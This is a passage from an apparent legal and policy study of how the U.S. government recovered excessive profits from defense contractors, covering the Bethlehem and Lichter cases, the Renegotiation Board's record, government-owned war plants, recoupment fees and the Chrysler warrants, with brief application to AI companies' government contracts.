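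The government's last argument was that 22 percent was far above the customary profit, which it took to be the 10 percent that many cost-plus contracts allowed. Black rejected this because contractors on such terms often made much more than the stated percentage, and because comparable ships built under those contracts had cost the government more than Bethlehem's had. Other suppliers had also made higher profits than Bethlehem. Salmon canneries, which sold much of their output to the government, averaged profits of 52 percent of cost in 1917. These comparisons prove that Bethlehem's profit was ordinary for its time, but not that it was reasonable, because the war had raised everyone's profits.

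Black granted that such profits "may justly arouse indignation" but held that judges could not make that feeling a rule of law. He listed what Congress could do instead, including fixing prices, limiting or taxing profits, and building its own factories. Justice Murphy agreed with the result but condemned a 22 percent profit on work with little or no risk. He thought that letting the government escape its bargains 24 years later would give citizens less reason to trust it. Justice Frankfurter dissented, arguing that federal courts should not help enforce an injustice. Ten weeks after the decision, Congress passed the first renegotiation statute.

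### Three subcontractors challenge the Renegotiation Act

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Lichter v. United States* (1948) decided the cases of three businesses that had refused to pay.

| | Lichter | Pownall | Alexander Wool Combing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | Construction, Cincinnati | Precision parts, Los Angeles | Wool combing, Lowell |
| Period | 1942 | 1943 | July 1941 to June 1943 |
| Excessive profits, according to officials | $70,000 | $628,373 | $67,500 |
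| Credit for taxes | $42,981 | $514,664 | $51,617 |
| Amount still owed | $27,019 | $113,709 | $15,883 |

None of the disputed profits came from a direct contract with the government. The Lichters had nine construction subcontracts, which they said they had won by competitive bidding. They signed four before the Act existed, and none contained a renegotiation clause. Alexander combed wool for private owners and knew that some of it would go into government orders, but did not know where the rest was going.

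The firms first objected that Congress had handed its lawmaking power to officials. The Constitution lets Congress delegate decisions if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them, but in the 1942 Act Congress had told officials to recover "excessive profits" without defining the term. Justice Burton, writing for the majority, answered that the power to support armies had to include enough power to delegate to make it work. He added that Congress already had experience of taxing excess profits, so the term had a meaning in context.

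His other answer was that officials had supplied the missing detail. The War Department issued a list of factors in August 1942. Congress had seen the list when it amended the Act that October, and it put a similar one into the statute in 1944. That answer is weaker today. Ring's *Presidential Power over Defense Contracts* (*New York University Law Review*, 2024) quotes a later Supreme Court opinion under which an agency cannot fix an unlawful delegation by choosing to read its powers narrowly. But the 1942 delegation had an advantage, because Congress knew how officials were using the power and kept extending it.

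The next objection was that the government was taking private property without the compensation the Fifth Amendment requires. Burton replied that recovering excessive profits was like setting a maximum price or collecting a tax. In 1924 the Court had allowed the government to recapture excess income from railroads on similar reasoning. Burton also argued that if Congress could draft men to fight for modest pay, it could certainly limit the profits of the people who supplied them.

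The comparison with soldiers is a powerful moral argument, but it would justify almost anything, including seizing a factory without payment. The comparison with price control is more useful legally because a price limit normally leaves the seller a reasonable return.

The firms also objected to the Act applying to contracts they had signed before it passed. The majority held that Congress could apply it to any war contract on which the final payment was still due on April 28, 1942. Burton noted that the cases did not raise the question of subcontracts already paid in full, or of contracts made directly with the government.

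Each firm had other arguments about its own case. The Lichters said that the Act exempted work won by competitive bidding. Pownall said that none of its contracts had exceeded $99,000, and that the order against it contained no findings and rested on data that officials had not disclosed. Alexander said that combing wool for private owners did not make it a subcontractor. The justices refused to consider these points because none of the three firms had asked the Tax Court to decide its case afresh, which firms had been able to do since February 1944. The orders were therefore final.

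This rule also answered the complaint that the boards' informal procedure was unfair. Due process required a proper hearing before an order became final, and the Tax Court offered one. Justice Douglas, dissenting in part, thought Congress had made the central board's orders final but not the departments' separate orders on 1942 business, so the Lichters could still have their hearing in an ordinary federal court. Justice Jackson dissented in the Lichter and Alexander cases.

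The U.S. Supreme Court majority in *Lichter* admitted that renegotiation was "capable of gross abuse" and that its rule could leave serious complaints without a remedy. The practical lesson for contractors was to dispute the amount first. Each of the three firms had sought only to have the whole Act struck down, and so gave up any chance of owing less. Courts have since cited the decision in 1,155 cases, most recently in June 2025.

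### Profit on sales or profit on capital

The Renegotiation Act of 1951 still gave judges no precise definition of excessive profits. According to the Joint Committee on Taxation, profits were excessive if officials found them so after considering the factors listed in the statute. Contractors could challenge the new Renegotiation Board's orders in the Tax Court, which had to develop its own method for identifying excessive profits.

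The U.S. Tax Court decided these cases afresh, so a contractor that appealed could end up owing more. The Renegotiation Board ordered Waltham Screw, a small manufacturer, to give up $37,951 in profits for 1951, then raised its claim to $50,000 after the company appealed (*Waltham Screw Co. v. Renegotiation Board*, U.S. Tax Court, 1958).

The U.S. Tax Court's early renegotiation opinions gave little idea of how it weighed the evidence. It was clearer in *Vaughn Machinery Co. v. Renegotiation Board* (1958). The judge began with the company's profit as a percentage of sales, then asked whether the statutory factors justified an unusually high figure. He found that Vaughn had made at least $200,000 in excessive profits in 1952, the amount the Board had set. On appeal, Vaughn conceded that the higher court could not review the amount, and it could argue only that the law exempted its sales (*Vaughn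 Machinery Company v. Renegotiation Board*).

Profit as a percentage of sales was a poor measure for aircraft makers because they relied heavily on government-supplied plant and equipment. In Boeing's case, the Tax Court measured profit against the capital the company itself had invested. Suppose two aircraft makers each sell $100 million of planes and earn $6 million. One owns its factory and has invested $60 million, so it earns 10% on its capital. The other uses a government factory and has invested $15 million, so it earns 40%.

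| | Own factory | Government factory |
|---|---|---|
| Profit as a share of sales | 6% | 6% |
| Profit as a share of the company's own capital | 10% | 40% |
| Profit above a 10% return on capital | None | $4.5 million |

Unlike the sales measure, the capital measure gives the public some credit for the factory it provided. It is no help with contractors with almost no capital of their own, and the Tax Court used it only in Boeing's case and three others involving aircraft or aircraft parts.

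The Renegotiation Board had also treated Boeing's heavy use of subcontractors as a reason to allow it less profit. The Chicago comment objects that choosing and managing subcontractors well is as useful as manufacturing well. The objection is fair, and the capital measure partly meets it. A company that subcontracts more work needs less capital, so the same percentage return already gives it fewer dollars.

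The Tax Court upheld 88.7 percent of the Board's determinations, measured in dollars. This high figure may reflect procedure more than the quality of the Board's work, because contractors had to prove the Board wrong, usually without knowing how it had treated similar companies. A few large cases could also account for much of the percentage.

### The government has to prove its case

In 1971 Congress moved these cases to the Court of Claims, which heard claims against the government. The following year, in a case brought by Lykes Brothers Steamship, that court shifted the burden of proving that a profit was excessive to the government. The contractor still had to show first that its accounts were accurate and produce evidence for any statutory factor it relied on. If the evidence was evenly balanced, the contractor would win.

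From then on, the court usually reduced the Board's figure or eliminated it. It eliminated the figure for Aero Spacelines, which had developed the "Guppies", unusual transport aircraft used by NASA, at its own risk and expense. No other company had a comparable business. The government offered too little evidence to establish any excessive profit, so the company kept all its profit.

Major Coat's case, decided in 1976, shows how the court used the factors. It first used the character of the business and the capital involved to choose similar companies, whose profits ranged from 9.5 to 13.2 percent of sales. It then used efficiency, risk and contribution to defense to place Major Coat within that range. For a company with $10 million of sales, the top and bottom of the range would differ by $370,000. The court treated Major Coat as one of the most efficient producers because the government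 had not proved otherwise.

The burden of proof changed, and the Court of Claims also compared companies more carefully than the Tax Court had and explained its reasoning more fully. Its methods could still be crude. Mason & Hanger ran four government-owned ammunition factories, and its profit rose from 1.66 percent of sales in 1965 to 2.37 percent in 1967. To find a reasonable profit, the court averaged the 1965 figure with the 2.7 percent that other operators of such factories had earned, which gives about 2.2 percent.

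The Chicago comment points out that the other operators' profits ranged from 1.7 to 6.7 percent, and that one of Mason & Hanger's engineering improvements saved $275,700 at a single plant in 1967. An average gave the company no particular credit for that saving, the kind of result Senator Taft had feared in 1942.

### Contractors ask for the Board's reasons

The Renegotiation Board did not publish its decisions or the reasons for them, but the Freedom of Information Act of 1966 gave companies a new way to get them. In 1970 a federal appeals court sided with Grumman, an aircraft maker, and ruled that the Board had to disclose its orders and opinions, subject to the Act's exemptions.

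The Supreme Court limited contractors' access to the Renegotiation Board's records. In 1974, in a case involving Bannercraft Clothing, it refused to hold up the Board's proceedings while contractors sued for records. In 1975, in a case involving Grumman Aircraft, it let the Board withhold reports that its staff and regional boards had written before the final decision. Those reports were often the fullest explanation of how officials had arrived at a contractor's excess profits.

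The Bannercraft ruling kept renegotiation from stalling every time a company asked for documents, but it also meant a contractor had to decide whether to accept a settlement before it knew how strong its case was. A contractor that could afford to litigate could get a fresh trial in the Court of Claims and, after Lykes, a better chance of winning.

### Can a 1958 law bring prices down?

Congress let renegotiation lapse in 1976. Ring argues that the President may still have the power to reduce defense prices under Public Law 85-804, a 1958 law that lets the President authorize changes to defense contracts. Officials have generally used it to help contractors, for example by raising their payments or protecting them against unusual risks.

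Ring's main example is TransDigm, an aircraft parts maker that buys companies with no competitors and raises their prices. It charged the government $7,495 for a part that cost $189 to make. The Defense Department's inspector general found excess profits on 105 of the 106 products it reviewed. TransDigm refunded $16 million in 2019, but after a 2022 hearing it refused a congressional committee's demand for another $21 million. Its chief executive said no law or policy limited its profit.

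The 1958 law allows "amendments or modifications of contracts" when the President thinks they would "facilitate the national defense". Ring argues that a modification can lower a price or raise it. A commission that reviewed Civil War arms contracts used the word for price cuts, and the word has the same meaning in the Renegotiation Act of 1951. The 1958 law made most of a 1941 wartime power permanent. When the House debated reviving that power in 1951, a committee chairman agreed that it would allow prices to go down as well as up.

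The law has several limits:

- The President can use it only during a national emergency and for six months afterwards. Ring notes that the emergency President Truman declared in 1950 is still in effect for this purpose.
- The President must find that the change would help national defense.
- Only agencies connected with national defense can use it.
- Spending above $500,000 needs further approval, which would not affect a price cut.
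- Congress listed six prohibited uses, all aimed at preventing overly generous treatment of contractors.

The present regulations mention only price changes that a contractor requests, so Ring recommends rewriting them. Ring also suggests a seven-member board to review each contractor's defense business as a whole every year.

History is a serious obstacle to reading the 1958 law as allowing price cuts. From 1951 to 1958, when both powers were available, the government raised prices under one law and recovered profits under the other. In 1981 Congress gave the President an express power to control excessive profits in an emergency, and in 1994 it repealed that power. The 1981 law would have been largely unnecessary if the 1958 law already allowed price cuts, and a court could easily read the repeal as a decision to end such cuts.

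The new power would also be harder to defend than the one in *Lichter*. The Renegotiation Act directed officials to look for excessive profits, whereas Ring concedes that the 1958 law, on one reading, identifies who may cut prices but gives no standard for doing so. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes for excessive delegation only twice, both times in 1935, and often gives Congress more room in military and foreign affairs. But in recent years it has demanded clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. Ring thinks price cuts would probably fall below that level, since TransDigm's disputed profits were only $21 million. However, Ring estimates that the Defense Department could be overpaying by at least $15 billion a year if TransDigm's pricing is typical, and a program large enough to recover that much would look much more like a decision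 that needs clear authority.

Even if the argument succeeds, it applies only to defense contracts. An AI company would have to accept less for its Pentagon work but could keep everything it earned from other customers. Ring also accepts that the government could not cut a price below the contractor's cost without paying compensation.

### What the cases would allow today

The government's position is strongest with a new contract, because it can insist on a clause that allows a later review of profits. A company that signs has accepted that risk. *Bethlehem* would then help the government, because a court that enforces a bargain as written would enforce that clause too. The Court of Claims cases suggest that the clause should also settle how to measure profit and who must prove that it is excessive.

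Measuring the profit may be harder than getting consent. According to Ring, contractors do not have to give the government cost data for commercial products, whatever the price. An AI service that a company sells to both the public and government agencies would probably count as commercial. A profit clause would therefore have to require cost records and set a rule for dividing the cost of training a model among its customers.

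To recover profits on existing contracts, the government would need a statute, or a court that accepts Ring's reading of the 1958 law. *Lichter* is good support for a wartime statute that covers work still awaiting final payment. It helps less against a company that contracts directly with the government, because none of the three firms in *Lichter* could claim that the government had broken a promise to them. A direct contractor could sue for breach of contract, and any damages it won might offset much of what the government recovered. *Lichter* also left open whether Congress can recover profits on contracts that have been fully paid.

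It is unclear how far *Lichter* applies outside wartime. Justice Burton stressed that the contracts were for war goods in wartime and that the wartime Act was temporary. But Congress kept the 1951 Act in force for 25 years, and judges applied it to work for NASA. This history suggests that courts would accept profit recovery outside a declared war, at least for defense and space work, but it gives less support for recovering profits from a civilian agency's purchase of office software.

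Of these decisions, Alexander Wool Combing goes furthest in applying profit recovery to companies without a government contract. The company had no dealings with the government, but government money eventually paid for some of the wool it combed. A cloud provider that runs an AI model for a defense contractor might be in a similar position, but a company that sells to the public and received only a research grant or a tax break would not be. Nothing in these decisions allows the government to renegotiate prices that private customers paid. Congress could still tax the profits, as it did in three wars. A company could also voluntarily pledge to share them, which raises separate questions about its duties to shareholders.

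## The Renegotiation Board, 1951 to 1979

Renegotiation began as a wartime measure, and the 1943 Act expired at the end of 1945. Congress passed another in 1948. During the Korean War, the Renegotiation Act of 1951 set up an independent Renegotiation Board, whose five members the President appointed with the Senate's consent. Until then, the departments that bought the weapons had also reviewed the contractors' profits.

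The new law was temporary too, but Congress kept renewing it, usually for two years at a time, and had renewed it twelve times by late 1975. GAO's *The Operations And Activities Of The Renegotiation Board* (1973), the first full audit of the agency, recommended longer extensions so that the staff could plan ahead.

The Board recovered far less than the wartime program, even relative to the sales it reviewed. Between fiscal 1962 and 1972 it found about 7 cents of excessive profit in every $100 of sales, compared with about $5 for the wartime boards.

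### From filing to refund

A contractor had to file a report if its yearly sales under covered contracts exceeded a minimum called the floor. The law covered contracts with the military departments, the space and atomic energy agencies and a few others, as well as subcontracts under them. Companies under common control had to add their sales together, so an owner could not avoid review by splitting a business.

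Headquarters staff checked each report and cleared companies whose profits were plainly not excessive. They sent the rest to a regional board, where an accountant and a negotiator examined the costs and met the company. Regional boards could settle cases involving profits of $800,000 or less, but the Renegotiation Board's five members in Washington made the final decision on larger ones. If a company would not agree to a refund, the Board could order one, and the company could then go to court. In fiscal 1958 the Board closed 1,577 cases and found excessive profits in 254 of them. Companies agreed to the refund in 202 cases, according to the Joint Committee on Internal Revenue Taxation's *Present Renegotiation Procedures and Suggestions Received for Changes in the Act* (1959).

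The weakest step was the initial screening of reports. By 1972, four professionals were screening about 4,800 reports a year, or roughly five each per working day. They cleared 91 percent of reports in fiscal 1972, up from 81 percent in 1968. GAO found that they relied mainly on profit as a share of sales, and sometimes cleared companies with higher returns on capital than those they sent for review.

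The reports were unreliable. When regional accountants examined 800 of them in fiscal 1970, their corrections raised the reported profits by $191 million, or 27 percent. Reports that headquarters cleared were never examined this way.

Some companies filed late or not at all. In September 1972 the Board was still seeking 916 missing reports. Companies could face a fine or prison only if prosecutors proved they had deliberately refused to file. The only indictment came in the 1950s, and prosecutors dropped the charge because a conviction might harm the contractor's town. Companies that filed late paid no interest, so delay was in effect a free loan. Almost half of the refunds in fiscal 1972 involved late reports, two of them nearly five years overdue.

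### How profits escaped review

Congress raised the floor for renegotiation from $250,000 of annual sales in 1951 to $1 million in 1956. This spared many small companies the paperwork at a modest cost to the government. Through June 1958, companies with sales below $1 million had accounted for $67 million of the $723 million in excessive profits the Board had found.

By the 1970s, much more of the Board's work involved small companies. GAO calculated that a $2 million floor would have eliminated a third of the refunds ordered in fiscal 1970 to 1972, but only $13 million of the $139 million involved. A $5 million floor would have eliminated two-thirds of the refunds and $46 million. The Board set its own minimum refund, which it doubled to $80,000 in fiscal 1973. It argued that smaller refunds were not worth pursuing after tax credits and possible court costs.

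The Act also contained 16 exemptions. The one for raw materials, which included crude oil and natural gas, dated from 1942. The premise was that the government could judge from world market prices whether it was paying too much. A related allowance gave the same advantage to companies that processed their own raw materials. Suppose an oil company spends $3 million pumping crude that would sell for $6 million, spends another $3 million refining it, and sells the fuel to the Air Force for $10 million. Its profit is $4 million. If the company can count the crude as a cost at its market price, the Board sees a profit of only $1 million.

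A market price shows what other buyers are paying, but not how much the seller earns. When producing countries drove up the price of oil in the 1970s, the gap between its price and its production cost grew much wider. Testifying for GAO in *Proposed Legislation to Revise and Extend the Renegotiation Act of 1951*, Gutmann (1977) told a House subcommittee that cartels had distorted the world price so much that it no longer reflected production costs, and supported ending the oil and gas exemption.

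The exemption for standard commercial articles covered goods and services that a company sold from stock or a price list. An item qualified only if at least 55 percent of its sales were not subject to renegotiation and the government paid no more than the lowest price charged to civilian buyers for comparable goods. Supporters said the commercial market had already tested the price. Critics replied that some listed items had only one supplier, and that a fair price for a small order could be excessive for a very large one.

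Companies could waive this exemption when it suited them. Suppose a company makes $1.6 million on $4 million of radios, $200,000 on $4 million of cable and $800,000 on $4 million of custom equipment, all sold to the government. The radios and cable qualify as commercial articles. If the company claims the exemption for the radios but waives it for the cable, it reports a profit of 12.5 percent of sales on the cable and custom equipment. Its margin on all three products is 21.7 percent.

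Nobody knew how often this happened. The Board asked Congress to repeal the exemption, but could not show that large profits were escaping renegotiation, because it believed it had no power to demand profit figures for exempt goods. Reported exempt sales fell from $2.2 billion in 1969 to $855 million in 1972, when they equaled 2.7 percent of the sales reviewed.

Another exemption covered part of the sales of new machinery with a useful life of more than five years. Congress had expected the government to sell off its stocks of such machinery after the Korean War, which would have hurt the manufacturers. The exemption was still in place twenty years later, although the sell-off had not happened.

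A House committee estimated in 1971 that 35 percent of defense sales from 1961 to 1970, or $194 billion, had escaped review because they fell below the floor, were exempt or the contractor failed to file. The estimate is rough because the committee assumed that each dollar of defense contracts produced another 75 cents of subcontracts, then subtracted the sales that the Board reviewed two years later.

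### What the Board recovered

The Board had found $723 million in excessive profits by June 1958, over $1.1 billion by June 1972 and $1.23 billion by June 1974. The table compares its results with those of the wartime boards, before credit for federal taxes.

| | Excessive profits | Sales reviewed | Per $100 of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second World War | $11 billion | $223 billion | $4.93 |
| Fiscal 1958 | $113 million | $27 billion | 42 cents |
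| Fiscal 1962–67 | $99 million | $200 billion | 5 cents |
| Fiscal 1968–72 | $184 million | $218 billion | 8 cents |

Exemptions cannot explain most of this decline, because the table counts only sales that the Board reviewed. Lower profits probably account for much of it, since the Board was mostly reviewing established suppliers, not firms making a weapon for the first time. But the Board's staff also shrank from 742 in 1953 to 314 in 1959 and 223 in 1972, so it was probably missing more excessive profits.

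After tax credits, the total through June 1972 came to $468 million, of which the main collecting agencies had received $351 million. Part of the difference was probably money that contractors were still disputing in court.

The Board also took credit for $818 million in voluntary refunds and price cuts that companies had reported by 1958. GAO later found that the Board generally did not check such claims, and that a contract had required one of the supposedly voluntary refunds. The Board had spent $26.6 million by 1958, about 5 percent of its estimated net recoveries if the voluntary refunds and price cuts are included. If they are excluded, it spent roughly 10 percent, compared with 1 percent for the wartime program.

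The Board cut its backlog by 441 cases in the year to mid-1958, leaving about 1,600. Some of the delay arose because contractors were still settling their final prices with the buying agencies.

### Small firms and a seller's market

The companies that had to repay were mostly small. GAO's *Causes Of Excessive Profits On Defense And Space Contracts* (1975) examined 526 findings of excessive profit from fiscal 1970 to 1973. In 76 percent of them, the company's total sales were below $10 million. Makers of military clothing and ordnance accounted for 27 percent of the findings. The companies' profits averaged 28 percent of cost and about 85 percent of capital before refunds, and still averaged 16 percent and 48 percent afterward.

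The Board had no written rules for weighing the factors the law told it to consider. One regional official described a rule of thumb that left large contractors with profits of less than 10 percent of sales and small ones with 10 to 14 percent. The Board had no similar rule for return on capital. One supplier of machine tool products kept a 116 percent return on capital after its refund, while comparable firms in its industry averaged less than 4 percent. The Board replied that industry averages were only a guide and that a company might have many good reasons for earning more.

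Without written rules, even the Board's own offices disagreed. GAO reviewed 209 cases in which the contractor had refused to settle and found that the Board's five members had accepted the regional board's figure in only 85.

Auditors traced 42 contracts held by 13 of the companies to find out what had caused the profits, and mainly blamed a seller's market created by the Vietnam War. Government demand for military clothing was 28 times higher in 1967 than in 1965. Seven of the clothing contracts attracted an average of 12 bids each, but the factories were so busy that the bidders had little reason to cut their prices.

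High volume also reduced costs after the parties had fixed the price. In 1967 a pump manufacturer agreed to a price of $39,100 a pump, based on an expected cost of $35,200. Its sales then grew so quickly that each pump cost only $23,900 to make, and its profit rose from the planned 11 percent of cost to 64 percent. Government auditors had recommended a price of $33,200, which would still have given the company a profit of 39 percent.

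These profits came largely from sudden demand and wrong cost estimates. According to the Chicago comment, recapturing profits from either cause did some economic harm. GAO thought renegotiation was still worthwhile because no purchasing officer could have foreseen the change. Both views can be right, since a refund can be fair to taxpayers and still weaken the incentive to expand production. The sample was not representative and included only companies that the Board had already caught, so it cannot show that large contractors rarely earned excessive profits.

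### McDonnell Douglas

Large companies had an advantage because the Board reviewed all of a company's government work together. GAO described four affiliated marine businesses whose combined profit was 19 percent of sales, although one of them made 45 percent. The Board took $275,000, which left the group with 16 percent. If it had held only the most profitable business to 16 percent, it would have taken about $850,000.

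McDonnell Aircraft merged with Douglas Aircraft in April 1967. The Board had found excessive profits at McDonnell in each of its last three reviews before the merger and none at Douglas. In its review of 1967, the merged company reported these results on its government work:

| | Sales | Profit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDonnell | $1,124 million | $98 million | 8.7% |
| Douglas, eight months | $495 million | $33 million | 6.6% |
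| Combined | $1,619 million | $131 million | 8.1% |

In November 1973 the Board asked the company to justify its combined profits in light of what each firm had earned before the merger. Three days later the company asked the Board to withdraw the question, arguing that the law required a review of the business as a whole. Board staff drafted a letter insisting on an answer but never sent it, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Renegotiation Board* (1974), the record of a hearing on the case. The accountants did not obtain separate figures for the two halves of the business until May 1974, and the company would not let them photocopy its working papers.

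In June 1974 a majority of the Board found $5 million of excessive profit for 1967 and none for 1968 or 1969. It reasoned that the two firms were in the same industry, had pooled their managers and knowledge, and could place a contract at whichever plant was more efficient. It also gave the company credit for risk because it was building seven models of the F-4 Phantom fighter.

One member, Goodwin Chase, dissented and would have taken $15 million for 1967 and $16 million for 1968. Chase believed that 1969 profits were also excessive but lacked the information to set an amount. The Phantom had been in production for about eight years, so Chase thought that the company had already learned most of what it would about building the plane. The government was also buying the plane without competition. In Chase's view, averaging hid McDonnell's high profits behind Douglas's low ones.

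Chase was right that averaging could hide excessive profits, but separating the two firms would not have settled the size of the refund. After earlier refunds, the Board had left McDonnell with profits of 7.6 percent of sales in fiscal 1965, 8.3 percent in fiscal 1966 and 8.7 percent in the last half of 1966. Applying those margins to McDonnell's 1967 results would have produced refunds of about $14 million, $5 million and less than $1 million, respectively. Chase's figures would have left McDonnell with about 7.5 percent in both 1967 and 1968.

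One argument for being stricter about 1967 profits was that most Phantom sales had shifted from firm fixed prices to incentive contracts, under which the government shared cost overruns, so McDonnell was probably taking less risk. But McDonnell earned only 7.3 percent in 1969, so a 7.5 percent limit would have produced no refund for that year. The Board members had no agreed standard for choosing among these margins, and they made their decision more than six years after the company earned the 1967 profits.

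Senator William Proxmire, whose subcommittee controlled the Board's budget, questioned Board members under oath that July. The chairman, William Whitehead, insisted that the company had provided everything the Board asked for. Chase accepted that this had eventually become largely true, but said the Board had backed down first and had never seen a full breakdown of costs.

### The Truth in Negotiations Act

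Opponents of renegotiation argued that better purchasing had made it unnecessary. They could point to the Truth in Negotiations Act of 1962, which generally required companies negotiating defense contracts worth more than $100,000 without competition to give the government accurate, complete and current cost data. If the data were defective, the government could reduce the price.

The Act makes it harder for a seller to hide what it knows, as Jack & Heintz did when the Navy asked for a lower price on its starters. But it does not limit profit. An honest estimate that proves far too high does not violate the Act, so the Act would not have recovered the pump manufacturer's extra profit unless the manufacturer's original data had been defective.

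It also did not apply to competitive bids, catalog or market prices, or prices set by law. Of the 42 contracts GAO examined, buyers had awarded 55 percent based on competition or on catalog or market prices, and only 26 percent based on the contractor's cost data. Some companies with large negotiated contracts refused to provide the data, and the government repeatedly had to waive the requirement.

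In one case under the Act, an ordnance maker had negotiated profits of 10 to 13 percent of cost on seven contracts worth $82 million but earned 14 to 32 percent. The government claimed back $3.9 million because the cost data for three of the contracts had been inaccurate. The Board attributed the high profits mainly to rising sales, which had lowered the cost of each item.

### Lapse and closure

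Congress let the Act lapse after September 30, 1976, which brought back the old profit ceilings on ships and aircraft. The Board continued to work on earlier years. In 1977 a House bill, H.R. 4082, would have made the law much stronger. It would have made the Board permanent, extended its coverage to every federal agency and required companies to report by division and product line. It would also have ended the oil and gas exemption, charged interest on excessive profits and let the Board subpoena records. Its one major concession was a $2 million floor.

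Gutmann supported most of the bill but opposed the higher floor, and reported no sign that the Board had written the guidelines GAO recommended in 1973. The bill never became law. Congress closed the Board in March 1979, with about 1,900 cases still waiting.

The Board was hard to defend because its decisions were slow and inconsistent, and by the 1970s it was mostly taking money from small firms while a large contractor like McDonnell Douglas could average its profits. But many of its faults came from the law or from its small staff, and H.R. 4082 would have corrected several of them. The Board's poor performance therefore explains why few people wanted to keep it as it was, but not why Congress rejected a stronger version.

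Industry pressure explains that better. Product-line reporting would have stopped diversified companies from averaging profits across their products, and oil companies would have lost their exemption, so the largest contractors had the most to lose. Pressure explains the timing less well, because contractors had opposed renegotiation since 1942 and Congress still kept renewing the 1951 Act until 1976.

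The end of the Vietnam War fits the timing better. By 1976 the surge in demand that had produced most of the excessive profits was over. In the quieter years from fiscal 1962 to 1967, the Board's findings were worth less than $9 million a year after taxes, and running the agency cost about $3 million in fiscal 1958. The Board probably still covered its costs, but the margin was small after counting contractors' expenses.

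All three explanations probably played a part. With the war over, Congress had less reason to keep the Board, its record gave supporters little to defend, and contractors had reason to oppose a stronger replacement. But the need for renegotiation had not disappeared. Evidence from the pump and clothing contracts suggests that excessive profits come with sudden increases in demand, so a country that closes its review board in quiet years may have to rebuild it during the next emergency.

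## Royalties, profit shares and equity in return for public funding

Renegotiation left officials to decide, sometimes six years after the event, how much profit a company should have kept. A government can avoid having to define excessive profit by settling the public's share when it provides the money. It can own what it pays for, charge a fee on later sales, claim part of any profit above an agreed level, or take shares in the company. These terms are hard to set because neither side yet knows what the venture will be worth, and a company that dislikes them may refuse the money.

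### Factories the government owned

In August 1940 the federal government's main lending agency, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, set up the Defense Plant Corporation to pay for factories that companies were unwilling to finance. The new corporation bought the buildings and machines, kept ownership and leased each plant to the company that would run it, often with an option to buy. A company that worked only for the Army or Navy might pay almost no rent, since it would have added any rent to the prices it charged them. The corporation came to own about 1,000 plants that had cost some $6.8 billion, according to Time.

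The public's financial return depended mostly on what the plants fetched afterward, and prices varied enormously.

| Plant | Buyer | Wartime cost | Sale price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coke ovens and blast furnaces on Bethlehem's own sites | Bethlehem Steel | $22 million | $22 million |
| Homestead, Duquesne and Braddock, Pennsylvania | A U.S. Steel subsidiary | Not comparable | $65 million, or 73% of cost counting rent already paid |
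| Geneva, Utah | U.S. Steel | About $200 million | $40 million, plus $7.5 million for inventories |

Bethlehem's purchase was unusual. Time reported estimates that some war plants might be worth as little as 25 percent of their cost when sold to private industry, because wartime construction had been expensive and the plants needed converting.

Officials described the price of the Pennsylvania plants as 100 percent of fair value, according to Time's *Big Steel Buys Again*. But the government had built the plants to connect with the buyer's existing mills, so they were incomplete on their own. A seller with only one practical buyer has little to bargain with except the threat to leave the plant idle.

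Geneva was a complete steelworks, and its cost had risen well above the $126 million that officials authorized in December 1941. U.S. Steel, which had built it for the government, at first refused to lease or buy it, partly because the law limited leases on large government metals plants to five years, as Time reported. In 1946 the government received six bids and accepted U.S. Steel's. The company also promised to spend at least $18.6 million converting the plant to peacetime production.

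The public therefore lost about $160 million on Geneva, though it had also received the wartime steel. The operators risked almost nothing, which explains why they were willing to take part. They could also earn a high return on the little capital they put in, as Boeing did in government plants. That advantage lasted well after the war. According to Marcus, in *Studies of the Defense Contracting Process*, the aircraft industry in 1961 had the lowest profit on sales of 21 manufacturing industries, at 2.2 percent, but the third-highest return on invested capital, at 11.6 percent.

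A purchase option makes the deal even more favorable to the company. The company will buy a plant if it turns out to be worth more than the option price and leave it with the government if it is worth less. Once the government sells a plant, it has no share in the plant's later earnings apart from ordinary taxes.

### Fees on products the government had paid to develop

A recoupment charge is a fee that the government collects when someone else buys a product it paid to develop. The Defense Department charged one on weapons sold to foreign governments from 1967, to control both American costs and the extent of those sales, according to GAO's *Military Exports* (1995). From 1979 it also required research and production contracts of $1 million or more to include a clause charging the contractor a fee on its commercial sales.

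The fee was a proportional share of the one-time costs of development and of setting up production. If the government spends $500 million developing an aircraft and expects 1,000 sales to all buyers, the charge is $500,000 an aircraft, and a foreign air force that orders 40 pays $20 million. The government receives the money as the sales happen. If there are no outside buyers, it loses only the refund it hoped for, because it still has the aircraft it wanted.

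The Department of Defense collected $129 million in fiscal 1988, according to its *Collection of Nonrecurring Costs from DoD Contractors*. It should have collected more. GAO's *Collecting Research and Development Costs on Commercial Military Sales* (1986) noted that earlier audits had found millions of dollars lost through weak procedures, and GAO's *Foreign Military Sales* (1998) found millions more that foreign customers had never paid.

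The government gave up the fee on companies' own sales for reasons other than poor collection. In 1992 the Defense Department proposed dropping it to reduce the financial and administrative burden on contractors, according to the department's *Recoupment of Nonrecurring Costs on Sales or Licensing of U.S. Items* (1992). GAO says the aim was to make American firms more competitive abroad. The fee on sales between governments stayed because the Arms Export Control Act required it, but the Defense Department said the administration would ask Congress to lift that requirement too.

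The complaint about competitiveness is partly justified. If the aircraft in the example sells for $20 million and the maker expects a 5 percent profit, the fee equals half that profit. The maker must absorb the fee or raise its price while competing with foreign rivals. The fee does not vary with the maker's profit, so it recovers costs without capturing a windfall. Dropping it may have won some extra orders, but it also gave money to exporters and foreign buyers on sales that would have happened anyway.

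### Warrants from Chrysler and the banks

A warrant is a right to buy a company's shares later at a price fixed now. If a government holds warrants at $13 and the shares rise to $30, each warrant is worth at least $17. If the shares stay below $13 until the warrants expire, the warrants are worth nothing. The company pays no cash unless it chooses to buy the warrants back. The cost falls on its other shareholders, who own a smaller part of the company once the holder uses the warrants.

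Chrysler was close to collapse when President Carter signed a rescue law in January 1980. The government guaranteed up to $1.5 billion of new loans and received warrants to buy 14.4 million shares at $13 each, according to EBSCO. Chrysler borrowed $1.2 billion and repaid it all. In September 1983 it bought back the warrants at auction for $311 million, or $21.60 each. This payment was about 26 percent of the amount borrowed, and the guarantee cost the budget nothing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chrysler Corporation Loan Guarantee Act of 1979*.

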